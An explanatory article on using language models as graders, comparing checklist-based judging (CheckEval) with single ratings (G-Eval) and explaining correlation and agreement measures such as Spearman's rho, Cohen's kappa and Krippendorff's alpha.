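# Language-model judges that grade with checklists, and how reliable they are

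## How a language model grades text, and how the grader is checked

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted to grade a model's output or actions. Developers use LLM judges to compare two versions of a chatbot, to find the bad answers among thousands, and to produce the reward signal when they train a new model. The judge receives an instruction, the text to grade and usually some source material, such as a news article, and returns a score, a label or a preference. The instruction can be a checklist, which is a list of yes/no questions about one output. The developer combines the answers into a score or a verdict. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs judge better with checklists than with a single rating, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure a judge.

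### Why word overlap gave way to LLM judges

Some model output is easy to grade, such as a sum with one right answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. A summary of a news article has no such answer key, because two good summaries of the same article can share few words. Dialogue is even harder to grade. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) attributes the difficulty to dialogue's "one-to-many nature". A remark can have many good replies, so a reply can differ from the reference reply and be just as good.

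For about twenty years, researchers graded generated text mainly by comparing it with a human-written reference. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, computes what share of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, used for summaries, counts the word sequences that the summary and reference share, and its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. These measures take little compute and always give the same score for the same text, but they don't measure meaning. A summary of a football match that swaps the winner and the loser can still score well because nearly all its words are unchanged. Mehri and Eskenazi tested a related overlap score by answering every turn of a set of conversations with the same string, made of the ten most common tokens in the data (a full stop,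 "i", "the" and so on). The string scored 3.6 points higher than a model trained on those conversations.

The references also had problems. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked three experts to rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. The reference summaries averaged 3.26 for coherence, while summaries made by copying the opening of the article averaged 4.16. Many of the references were bullet points strung together, and some still contained click-bait. An output could therefore lose marks for differing from a reference that the experts had not rated highly.

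Researchers turned to language models as graders in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave several models the same instructions and questions as three English teachers, an approach they describe as the first of its kind. The teachers and models rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a small early language model. The teachers and the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, preferred the human stories on all four qualities tested. Two weaker models showed no clear preference, so the ability to judge evidently depended on the model.

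Two other results from that year explain why the practice spread so quickly. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) compared automatic scores of summaries with human ratings, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-L reached 0.165 and their GPT-4 judge reached 0.514. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) puts the cost of grading 1,600 summaries with ChatGPT at about $3.20 and estimates that human grading costs 10 to 20 times as much.

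### Three ways to put the question

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a rating on a scale. For example, a developer gives the judge an article and a summary and asks it to rate the summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and the judge returns "4". This takes only one call per output, and the developer can average the ratings. However, the instruction doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4.

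A developer can instead show the judge two outputs and ask which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks for three examples of how the American central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One assistant says three times that the money supply will grow. The other explains the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs, and the judge picks the second answer. Zheng and colleagues expect such comparisons to change less than absolute scores when the judge model changes, and to catch small differences that a rating misses. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred.

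The third form is the checklist, in which the judge answers a series of yes-or-no questions. For the same news summary, it might answer four. Does every name in the summary appear in the article? Does the summary state the main event? Is every sentence grammatical? Is the summary free of repetition? If the developer scores by the share of yes answers, as *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does, three yeses and one no give 0.75. The "no" shows which requirement the summary failed.

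Ratings and preferences are both overall judgements, in which the judge gives one rating, label or preference for the whole output or for one broad quality of it, such as coherence. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions, using three terms from educational testing: "holistic" for a single verdict, "analytic" for separate scores on several qualities, and "atomic" for criteria so small that each can only be answered yes or no. The paper describes a steady move from holistic towards atomic evaluation, but this trend doesn't show whether atomic evaluation works better.

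### SummEval and Topical-Chat

To test a judge, researchers have it grade outputs that people have already rated, then compare its grades with the human ratings. Research on checklists often uses the same two collections of human ratings.

SummEval, the collection that Fabbri and colleagues built, holds summaries of 100 news articles by 16 different models, which makes 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each one from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

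- Coherence: the sentences build into a well-organised whole.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency: each sentence, taken alone, is well formed.
- Relevance: the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

A summary can score well on one of the four qualities and badly on another. One summary in the collection describes a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, and says the incident was caught on "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, which suggests that they based all four ratings on a general impression.

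Topical-Chat was originally a large set of conversations between people on eight broad topics, which Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues collected for training chatbots (*Topical-Chat*, 2023, originally published in 2019). The ratings used to test LLM judges came from Mehri and Eskenazi. They took 60 points in these conversations and gathered six replies for each, four from a trained model under different settings and two from people. Three of their annotators, all dialogue researchers, rated each of the 360 replies on six qualities. Tests of LLM judges usually keep four of these, which *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) lists as naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. A reply is grounded if it makes proper use of a fact the speaker was given.

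The summaries and replies in both collections come from older models, far weaker than those of 2026. A judge that can tell clumsy text from decent text may do less well when all of the text is decent.

### Human correlation

Human correlation is the usual yardstick on both collections. It measures how closely the judge's scores rank outputs as human scores do. Suppose that people have rated five summaries from 1 to 5, and that a judge has scored them with a checklist from 0 to 1:

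| Summary | Human rating | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The judge has B and C the wrong way round and everything else in order. Spearman's ρ works from the differences in rank. With n items and no ties,

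ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90.

Kendall's τ compares how the judge and the people order each pair of summaries. Five summaries make ten pairs; the judge orders nine of them as the people did and reverses one, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores themselves fit a straight line, and here it is 0.92. Like Spearman's ρ, both range from −1, for opposite orders, to 1. The three measures give different numbers for the same judge and data, so a ρ from one study and a τ from another are not comparable.

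None of the three coefficients measures whether the judge is harsh or generous. If the judge in the table halved all its scores, every coefficient would stay the same. In Chiang and Lee's study, the teachers rated how enjoyable the stories were, giving the human-written ones 3.78 on average and GPT-2's 2.59, while ChatGPT gave them 2.44 and 1.59. ChatGPT was much harsher but put the two groups in the same order. Getting the order right is enough for comparing systems, but not for deciding whether an answer is fit to send to a customer, which depends on the level of the score.

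Language models tend to grade in whole numbers and to favour one of them, so many outputs tie with a score of 3. Liu and colleagues broke these ties by averaging the ratings the model might have given, weighted by probability. Without this step, Spearman's ρ for their GPT-4 judge fell from 0.514 to 0.502, but Kendall's τ rose from 0.418 to 0.446. They attribute the rise to the ties rather than to better judging.

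A grader can be good enough to rank systems but too noisy to trust on any one reply. For example, the automatic measure that Mehri and Eskenazi proposed had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.42 on Topical-Chat when they compared individual replies, and 1.0 when they first averaged each system's scores. The second correlation was higher because averaging cancels random error and there were only a handful of systems to rank.

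Agreement between human raters gives a rough guide to what counts as a high correlation. Mehri and Eskenazi's annotators correlated with one another at 0.49 on naturalness and 0.71 on the use of the given fact. A judge that correlates with human ratings at 0.5 or 0.6 on Topical-Chat therefore predicts them about as well as one rater predicts another. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because researchers usually compare its scores with the average of several raters, which is less noisy than a single rater's scores.

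### Agreement beyond chance: kappa and alpha

When the verdict is pass or fail there is little to rank, and the natural measure is how often judge and human give the same answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines this raw agreement as the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Take 100 outputs, of which the judge passes 90 and the human also passes 90:

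| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 + 2 = 84 outputs, a raw agreement of 84%. But two graders who each passed 90% of outputs at random would both pass an output 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance alone produces 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually fill:

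κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, so 0.11 is poor. It is low because the judge caught only two of the ten outputs that the human failed, as the table shows. A judge that passed every output without reading it would have higher raw agreement, at 90%, but a kappa of 0.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally. This suits pass/fail grades, but on a five-point scale it counts a 4 against a 5 as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Mehri and Eskenazi chose correlation over kappa for that reason. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested models on 20 sets of human labels, using kappa for categories and Spearman's ρ for graded ratings. Recent audits often report several measures. For example, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives accuracy, kappa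 and Spearman's ρ for the same eight judges.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement among the judges to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also weight each disagreement by its size, and it can be calculated even when some judges skipped items.

Alpha can measure how far different judge models agree on the same items, without any human grades. Lee and colleagues call this inter-evaluator agreement and make it central to their case. It is separate from correlation with human grades.

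Among SummEval's human raters, alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts, and Fabbri and colleagues considered both too low. They asked the experts to reconsider the summaries on which one expert's score differed widely from the others', this time with the others' scores visible, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that gain must come from corrected mistakes, but some may come from experts moving towards their colleagues' scores, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The average scores of the experts and the crowd workers were almost uncorrelated. Fabbri and colleagues used only the experts' ratings to test automatic measures, so "correlates with humans" on SummEval can mean that a measure correlates with three people who had written about summarisation and had seen each other's scores.

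*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, first used the same four qualities, but agreement among its annotators was about zero because they could not tell the qualities apart. The study then used only coherence and consistency.

### Repeatable and wrong

A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when somebody repeats it or another judge makes it, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. Averaging more runs reduces random error but not systematic error.

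The clearest example of a judge that is perfectly reliable but measures nothing is one that passes every answer, since it gives the same verdict every time. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a thermometer welded to one reading, and test how closely real judges resemble it. They edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the wording, so a good judge should keep its verdict. Others changed whether the evidence supported the claim, for instance by saying that a method shown to work in one river basin works in all basins, so a good judge should change its verdict. Human annotators, not a model, decided which kind each edit was. With seven judges set to be about equally consistent, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the wording edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that affected whether the evidence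 supported the claim. These judges would have scored very well in a study that checked only consistency.

A judge can also go wrong because it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in a system where several AI agents work together. The study was meant to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but the judge was asked about any statement incompatible with the facts, which included an agent's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judge models made the same error when the researchers scored them in the same way. A better model would not have helped, and agreement among the three would have looked like confirmation.

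*LLJ Cards* (2026) locates this kind of failure with a scheme from political science. A researcher starts from a loose concept, defines it, chooses an indicator (here the judge and its prompt), and obtains scores. The scores are valid if they can be read as statements about the concept as defined. Errors can enter at any step, and they occur even on standard test sets. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three papers asked a language model to grade "fluency", one of SummEval's criteria. One paper kept the original definition but mixed in language about "disfluency", another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The scales also differed, and the models saw summaries one or two at a time, while SummEval's annotators had seen them in groups of five. If such a judge correlates poorly with the human ratings, it is hard to tell whether the model graded badly or was given a different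 task from the annotators.

Lee and colleagues argue that breaking a broad quality into yes/no questions makes different judge models agree far more with one another and brings their scores closer to human ratings. Others argue that a capable model grades just as well without a checklist, making one overall judgement from a well-written instruction. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend comparing the verdicts of any kind of judge with human labels for the specific task before relying on it.

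## The case for checklists: CheckEval

CheckEval turns one broad quality of a text, such as relevance, into a list of 20 to 35 yes/no questions. Lee and colleagues first posted the method in 2024 and published it at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They observe that judge models of similar ability often rate the same text differently, and they attribute this to the instructions the models receive. A quality such as fluency covers several things at once, so one model may lower its rating for a missing capital letter while another considers only how smoothly the text reads. The rating scale adds to the disagreement because each model draws the line between a 3 and a 4 in a different place.

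Lee and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation. Their experiments test the remedy, a checklist, which narrows the questions, reduces the scale to two points, and averages many answers into the final score, cancelling some of the noise in each. Any of these three changes could produce a better result.

### From seed questions to a finished checklist

In the first step, Lee and colleagues took each quality's definition from the test collection, split it by hand into parts called sub-dimensions, and wrote one to three yes/no "seed" questions for each part. They split fluency, for example, into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They had found that a language model doing this alone often strayed from the collection's definitions. They also kept the seeds fairly general, because very narrow ones led the model to write questions in the next step that missed the original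 point.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then adds questions in two ways. Diversification produces questions about other aspects of the same quality, and elaboration breaks a seed question into more specific ones. From the seed "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", diversification gives a question about whether every sentence is complete, and elaboration gives one about the spelling of names. Both work directly from the human-written seeds rather than from each other's output, which keeps the new questions close to the originals.

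Next, GPT-4o filters the list. It deletes a question if "yes" would not mean a better text, if the question belongs to a different quality, if it repeats another, or if it concerns a detail too small to matter. It may not reword anything or add anything. In practice it deletes little: 9 of 122 questions for SummEval and 1 of 106 for Topical-Chat. The SummEval checklists grew as follows:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
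|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed questions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Added by diversification | 7 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Added by elaboration | 13 | 14 | 24 | 21 |
| Deleted by the filter | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Final checklist | 23 | 29 | 35 | 26 |

The relevance checklist shows how much CheckEval depends on its seed questions. The five seeds for relevance ask whether the summary covers all the critical points, keeps to the main topic, uses the source's terminology, includes the source's key terms and phrases, and includes only important points. Diversification added 5 questions and elaboration added 21, for a total of 31, which filtering reduced to 26. Two of the five seeds concern wording, which is not part of SummEval's definition of relevance, and they reward something close to the word overlap that LLM judges were supposed to replace. A summary that rewrites a technical article in plain English can satisfy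 the definition and still fail the question "Does the summary use the same terminology or jargon as the source?"

To grade a summary, the judge model receives the article, the summary, the definition of the quality and a group of questions from the same sub-dimension, and answers each question yes or no. The score for a quality is the share of its questions answered yes. Asking questions in groups costs less than asking them one at a time, and made no noticeable difference in a pilot. Grading all 1,600 SummEval summaries with GPT-4o cost about $22.

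### Scoring one reply for naturalness

Lee and colleagues examine a reply from Topical-Chat. Two people are discussing concerts, and the next speaker has a fact to use: in 2002 four concertgoers sued over a Creed concert because it was so bad. The speaker replies that they have heard this before and think "it was really cool". The human annotators gave the reply 3 out of 3 for naturalness.

With Mistral Large as the judge, the answer was yes to seven of the example's eight questions, including whether the message is clear, whether the tone is consistent and whether the grammar is free of major errors. The answer was no to the question of whether each sentence relates directly to the topic, so the score is 7/8, or 0.88. The comparison method is Liu and colleagues' G-Eval, in which the judge gives one rating for each quality. G-Eval rated the same reply 2. To compare the numbers, Lee and colleagues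 put them all on a scale from 0 to 1, where the human rating of 3 becomes 1 and the G-Eval rating becomes (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25.

That conversion probably exaggerates the gap. It assumes that G-Eval rated naturalness from 1 to 5, but elsewhere the paper gives the scale as 1 to 3, which would convert a 2 to (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.50. One of the yes answers is also doubtful, because the judge found no unnecessary repetition in a sentence that contains "I think" twice. But a reader can find and dispute that specific answer, which isn't possible with a single score of 2. For a developer who wants to know what to fix, this may be the most useful property of a checklist, and it doesn't depend on any correlation.

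### Correlation with human ratings

Lee and colleagues ran both methods with twelve judge models, nine with open weights and three from OpenAI. The table gives Spearman's ρ with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities in each collection.

| Judge model | SummEval, G-Eval | SummEval, CheckEval | Topical-Chat, G-Eval | Topical-Chat, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
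| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
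| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The checklist did better with all twelve models on SummEval and with ten of them on Topical-Chat, where it did slightly worse with Qwen2.5 72B and much worse with Mistral Small. The mean rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.48 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat.

Most of that rise comes from models that did badly with ratings. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.35 on Topical-Chat and Mistral Small gained 0.26 on SummEval, while the models with the best G-Eval results gained between 0.01 and 0.03. The models therefore ended up much closer together, and the standard deviation of their correlations on SummEval fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On this evidence, a developer who must use a small or unfamiliar model has more to gain from a checklist than one who can pay for the best judge.

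CheckEval's advantage over G-Eval on SummEval is smaller when measured by Kendall's τ, with a mean of 0.42 against 0.36, and G-Eval is slightly ahead for two of the Qwen models. Ties may explain part of the difference between the two measures, as they did for Liu and colleagues. A rating from 1 to 5 can take only five values, while 26 questions allow 27 scores. Lee and colleagues also took a single sampled rating from each judge, without G-Eval's probability weighting, so the ties remained.

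The averages also hide large differences between qualities. Taking the mean of the published SummEval figures over the twelve judges gives:

| Quality | G-Eval, mean ρ | CheckEval, mean ρ | Judges for which CheckEval is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 5 of 12 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 11 of 12 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 of 12 |

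With checklists, nearly every judge improved greatly on coherence and fluency. On relevance there was no improvement on average, and nine of the twelve judges did better with a plain rating. The seed questions about terminology may be one reason. The pattern is similar on Topical-Chat. Almost every judge improved on engagingness and naturalness, but on both coherence and groundedness, six improved and six got worse. On groundedness, which concerns the use of the given fact, Mistral Small fell from 0.69 to 0.48 and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.62 to 0.47.

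Lee and colleagues also separated the texts that people had rated 3 or higher from the rest. Most text that models produce today would fall in this upper group. Among the better summaries, CheckEval's correlation for fluency was 0.34 and G-Eval's was 0.16. Among the better replies, the correlations for engagingness were 0.60 and 0.42. Among the poor texts, CheckEval usually did better than G-Eval, but it did worse on SummEval's fluency and Topical-Chat's groundedness. Lee and colleagues suggest that it did worse on fluency because its questions follow a strict grammatical definition, while SummEval's annotators had judged general readability.

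A third collection, QAGS, contains news summaries with yes/no labels for factual consistency. CheckEval had the higher ρ there for nine of the twelve judges. Both Gemma models were among the exceptions, and the smaller one's ρ fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

### Agreement among the judges

On SummEval, agreement among all twelve models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.09 with G-Eval and 0.48 with CheckEval. On Topical-Chat it was 0.06 and 0.45, so the gain was about 0.39 on each dataset. Lee and colleagues give the average improvement as 0.45, which matches the mean over both datasets and all six groupings they report (all models, large, medium, small, OpenAI's, and the three that correlated best with human ratings).

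Agreement depends heavily on model size. The three large open models reached 0.67 on both collections, but the three small ones reached only 0.24 on SummEval and 0.17 on Topical-Chat. The 0.24 comes mostly from relevance, where the small models agreed at 0.67, compared with 0.17 on fluency, 0.08 on coherence and 0.02 on consistency. Their total scores still correlated with human ratings at about 0.42, presumably because errors on single questions partly cancel when a score averages dozens of questions. A small judge's total score may therefore be usable, while its individual answers, which are supposed to explain the score, are not.

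G-Eval's very low alphas look suspect when compared with Fleiss' kappa, which Lee and colleagues also report and which extends kappa to more than two judges. On yes/no data with this many ratings, alpha and Fleiss' kappa should be equal to about three decimal places. They are for CheckEval, but for G-Eval they are far apart. For example, groundedness on Topical-Chat is scored only 0 or 1, and the three large models there have an alpha of 0.003 and a kappa of 0.73. Real disagreement between the models would have lowered both. Something else must be lowering alpha, perhaps stray values in the output or a calculation error, so kappa gives the safer comparison.

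Kappa also makes the most important control easier to interpret. The checklist's advantage would be an artefact if two-point scales produced more agreement than five-point scales simply because they are coarser. To test this, Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's ratings to yes/no after the fact, once counting the middle of the scale as yes and once as no. The middle column below shows whichever conversion gave the higher kappa.

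| Judges and collection | G-Eval, original ratings | G-Eval, converted to yes/no | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, SummEval | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Three large, SummEval | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Three small, SummEval | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| All twelve, Topical-Chat | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Three large, Topical-Chat | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Three small, Topical-Chat | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
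| Three best, Topical-Chat | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The coarser scale accounts for about a third of the gap on SummEval and nearly half on Topical-Chat. Across all twelve judges, the remaining gain in agreement is 0.20 on SummEval and 0.06 on Topical-Chat. For the small models and the three best ones, no gain remains on Topical-Chat. QAGS allows an even more direct test because G-Eval already uses a 0 or 1 scale there, so the comparison is between one yes/no verdict and many. With checklists, kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.41 on one half of the collection and from 0.29 to 0.34 on the other. Checklists seem to make judges agree more, but by much less than the headline figure.

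Even these comparisons are not exactly like for like, because G-Eval's kappa covers one rating per text, while CheckEval's appears to pool all the individual answers for a quality. Judges can get a high pooled kappa by agreeing about which questions are hard to satisfy. Suppose a checklist asks whether a summary is in English and whether it covers every critical point, and two judges answer yes to the first question and no to the second for every summary. Their kappa is 1, but every summary scores 0.5, so the checklist can't rank them. This could help explain the odd result for relevance, the quality on which the twelve judges agreed most (an alpha of 0.76) but the correlation with people did not improve.

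Lee and colleagues compare the large models' agreement of 0.67 with agreement of about 0.7 among SummEval's human experts. But *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) points out that the experts could see one another's scores in their second round. The judge models never saw one another's answers, which counts in their favour, but they were answering narrow questions, while the experts were choosing scores on a five-point scale. The two numbers were measured too differently to show that the judges agree with one another as well as people do.

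### Other explanations for the gain

A checklist requires more computation than a single rating, and that alone might improve the results. To test this, Lee and colleagues sampled three G-Eval ratings for each Topical-Chat reply and averaged them. The correlation stayed at 0.639, compared with 0.645 for CheckEval. However, they ran this test only with Mistral Large, the strongest judge in the study, for which the checklist had almost no advantage to explain. They also did not report whether averaging made different judges agree more, which is where one would expect it to help, because each original rating was a single random draw.

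Asking the judge to explain its rating doesn't seem to produce the same benefit either. SEEval, a 2025 method that does this, averaged 0.41 on SummEval, barely above G-Eval's 0.40 and well below CheckEval's 0.48. Its Topical-Chat results are harder to use because the published figures for Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B are identical to four decimals on every quality, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

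CheckEval weights every question equally, although inventing a fact is a worse fault in a summary than a stray capital letter. Lee and colleagues tried fitting a weight for each question by linear regression on a fifth of the SummEval data, repeating this with five different samples. Weighting raised ρ for two of the twelve judges and lowered it for the rest, with the largest drop, from 0.43 to 0.38, for Llama 3.1 8B. The regression may have fitted noise, since it had more than a hundred questions and only a fifth of the summaries. The result supports equal weights as a default for SummEval. It provides little evidence about tasks in which one failure should make the whole output fail, because a weighted average can't express that rule.

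The filter raises ρ only slightly, from 0.479 to 0.482 on SummEval and from 0.545 to 0.555 on Topical-Chat. It deleted only ten questions across both collections, so a larger effect would have been surprising.

### The human studies

Lee and colleagues recruited three annotators with experience in evaluation research and at least the training of a doctoral student in computer science. In one study, the annotators reviewed the checklist questions, about 28 per quality for SummEval and 26 for Topical-Chat. They approved most of them, and all three gave the same answer on 68% of the SummEval questions and 63% of the Topical-Chat ones. Lee and colleagues preferred this exact-match rate to kappa because kappa is erratic when nearly every answer is yes. But exact match is also hard to interpret in that case, since three people who each approved 90% of questions at random would all give the same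 answer 73% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 57%, for relevance, the quality whose checklist failed to improve on ratings.

The annotators also filled in checklists as if they were the judges, answering the questions for all four qualities on 20 summaries chosen to range from poor to good. Their answers were then compared with the original human ratings. With only 20 items, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to separate a good method from a mediocre one.

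To measure how much people agree when they use a checklist, Lee and colleagues had annotators answer its questions for 100 summaries, a number based on a pilot study. Because of cost, the questions covered only relevance. They report about 10,000 questions per annotator, although 100 summaries with the final 26 questions come to 2,600. The judge models already agreed most on relevance, so the study can't show whether people would agree on questions about coherence or consistency, where the models agreed less.

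### Where yes/no questions fit badly

Checklists distinguish poorly between very bad texts. A reply that ignores the given fact and one that mentions it but garbles it both get a no on most of the groundedness questions, so both score near zero. A rating leaves room for degrees of badness, and Lee and colleagues think this is why G-Eval did better on poor replies. Losing these distinctions is a problem for developers who need to know whether a weak system is improving, but not for those who only want to reject bad output.

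Lee and colleagues also expect difficulty with longer texts, even those only two or three times the length of the short texts in these collections. If the first half of a report is clear and the second half is muddled, neither yes nor no is a good answer to "Is the message clear?" The judge could answer the question separately for each section, but then longer documents would produce more answers, and someone would have to decide how to combine them.

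CheckEval also requires someone to choose the sub-dimensions and write the seeds for every new kind of task, and Lee and colleagues say the time this takes is hard to predict. They propose a large bank of ready-made questions from which a system could assemble a checklist. They leave open whether the method works for stories, translation or long answers to questions, and whether it would combine well with techniques such as debate between several judges.

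### Tests with newer judge models

All twelve judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the gains were smallest for the strongest of them, so current models may no longer need a checklist. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran G-Eval's original SummEval prompts with five recent judges: three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. Alpha was 0.54, far above the 0.09 that Lee and colleagues reported for the same method and slightly above their 0.48 for the checklist.

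Better models probably don't fully explain the higher agreement. Han and Kim used a version of alpha that treats a 4 against a 5 as a small disagreement, and three of their five judges come from one company and may give similar ratings for that reason. The doubts about the earlier alphas also apply here. But whatever the causes, the claim that judges hardly agree when they give ratings no longer holds for current models.

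Han and Kim also tested whether broad criteria were the main cause of disagreement. They split SummEval's guidelines for the four qualities into 14 narrower criteria and showed them to the judges as a list, while still asking for a single rating from 1 to 5 on each quality. Alpha fell from 0.58 to 0.56. Kendall's τ with the experts' ratings fell from 0.50 to 0.48, a change small enough to be chance. Listing narrower criteria was not enough for these judges, so any benefit from a checklist would have to come from answering each part separately or from averaging the answers.

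*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) comes closer to a replication. Zhou and Tan tested their software library's version of CheckEval on 100 SummEval summaries, using GPT-5 mini to write the questions and GPT-5 to answer them. Pearson's r with the expert ratings was 0.81 for fluency, 0.71 for consistency, 0.69 for coherence and 0.54 for relevance. The method evidently still works with a model from 2025, though relevance is again the weakest dimension. However, they changed some of the original prompts and forced the output into a fixed format. They also did not ask GPT-5 for a plain rating of the same summaries, so we can't tell how much of the correlation is due to the checklist and how much to GPT-5.

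*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve a judge. Its experiments covered several ways of generating checklists but, as the paper acknowledges, may have missed methods that start from predefined criteria, as CheckEval does. The missing experiment would have the same current models judge the same summaries twice, once with CheckEval's questions and once with a well-written request for a rating.

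## The case for a new checklist for each task

CheckEval applies one fixed list to every text of a kind, which makes sense for news summaries because they all serve the same purpose, but users ask chatbots for many different things. If a user asks for three side effects of a drug, "Is the reply relevant?" leaves the judge to work out what the user needed. The judge can answer "Does the reply list three side effects?" by counting. Many researchers therefore write a new checklist for each request. They often call it a rubric, a word that Chen and colleagues use for any structured set of explicit criteria, including graded ones.

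There is some evidence that concrete lines are easier for judges to apply. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judge models check research reports against 931 yes/no lines written for 65 questions. The judges disagreed on 14–15% of the lines about listing items or going into depth, and on 27.9% of those about critical analysis. But judges can still get concrete lines wrong. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human grader 78.0% of the time on students' chemistry exams graded with yes/no lines written for each question, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples.

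### Who writes the lines

InFoBench, a 2024 test of how well models follow instructions, uses checklists written by people, who split each instruction into requirements that a reply either meets or fails. The score is the share of requirements met across the whole test, as Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues explain in *Prosa* (2026). Longer checklists therefore count for more. If a model meets nine of ten requirements on one request and neither of two on another, its score is 9/12 = 0.75, while the average of its scores on the two requests is 0.45.

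Physicians wrote the checklist lines for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test built on 5,000 medical conversations, and gave each line a weight. Expert lists take a lot of time to produce. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) puts the work on each of its 820 reasoning problems at about 11 person-hours, to write and review the problem, its answer and its checklist. The checklists have a median of six lines, and each line has to contain what the judge needs. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" is acceptable, but if the line left out the length, the judge would have to solve the problem to check it.

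Models can write checklists far more cheaply than people can. TICK (2024) prompts a model to turn each request into yes/no questions, then scores a response by the share answered yes. WildBench (2024) pairs each of 1,024 real user requests with a model-written checklist that people revised. Its judge uses the checklist as guidance but still gives a single overall rating from 1 to 10.

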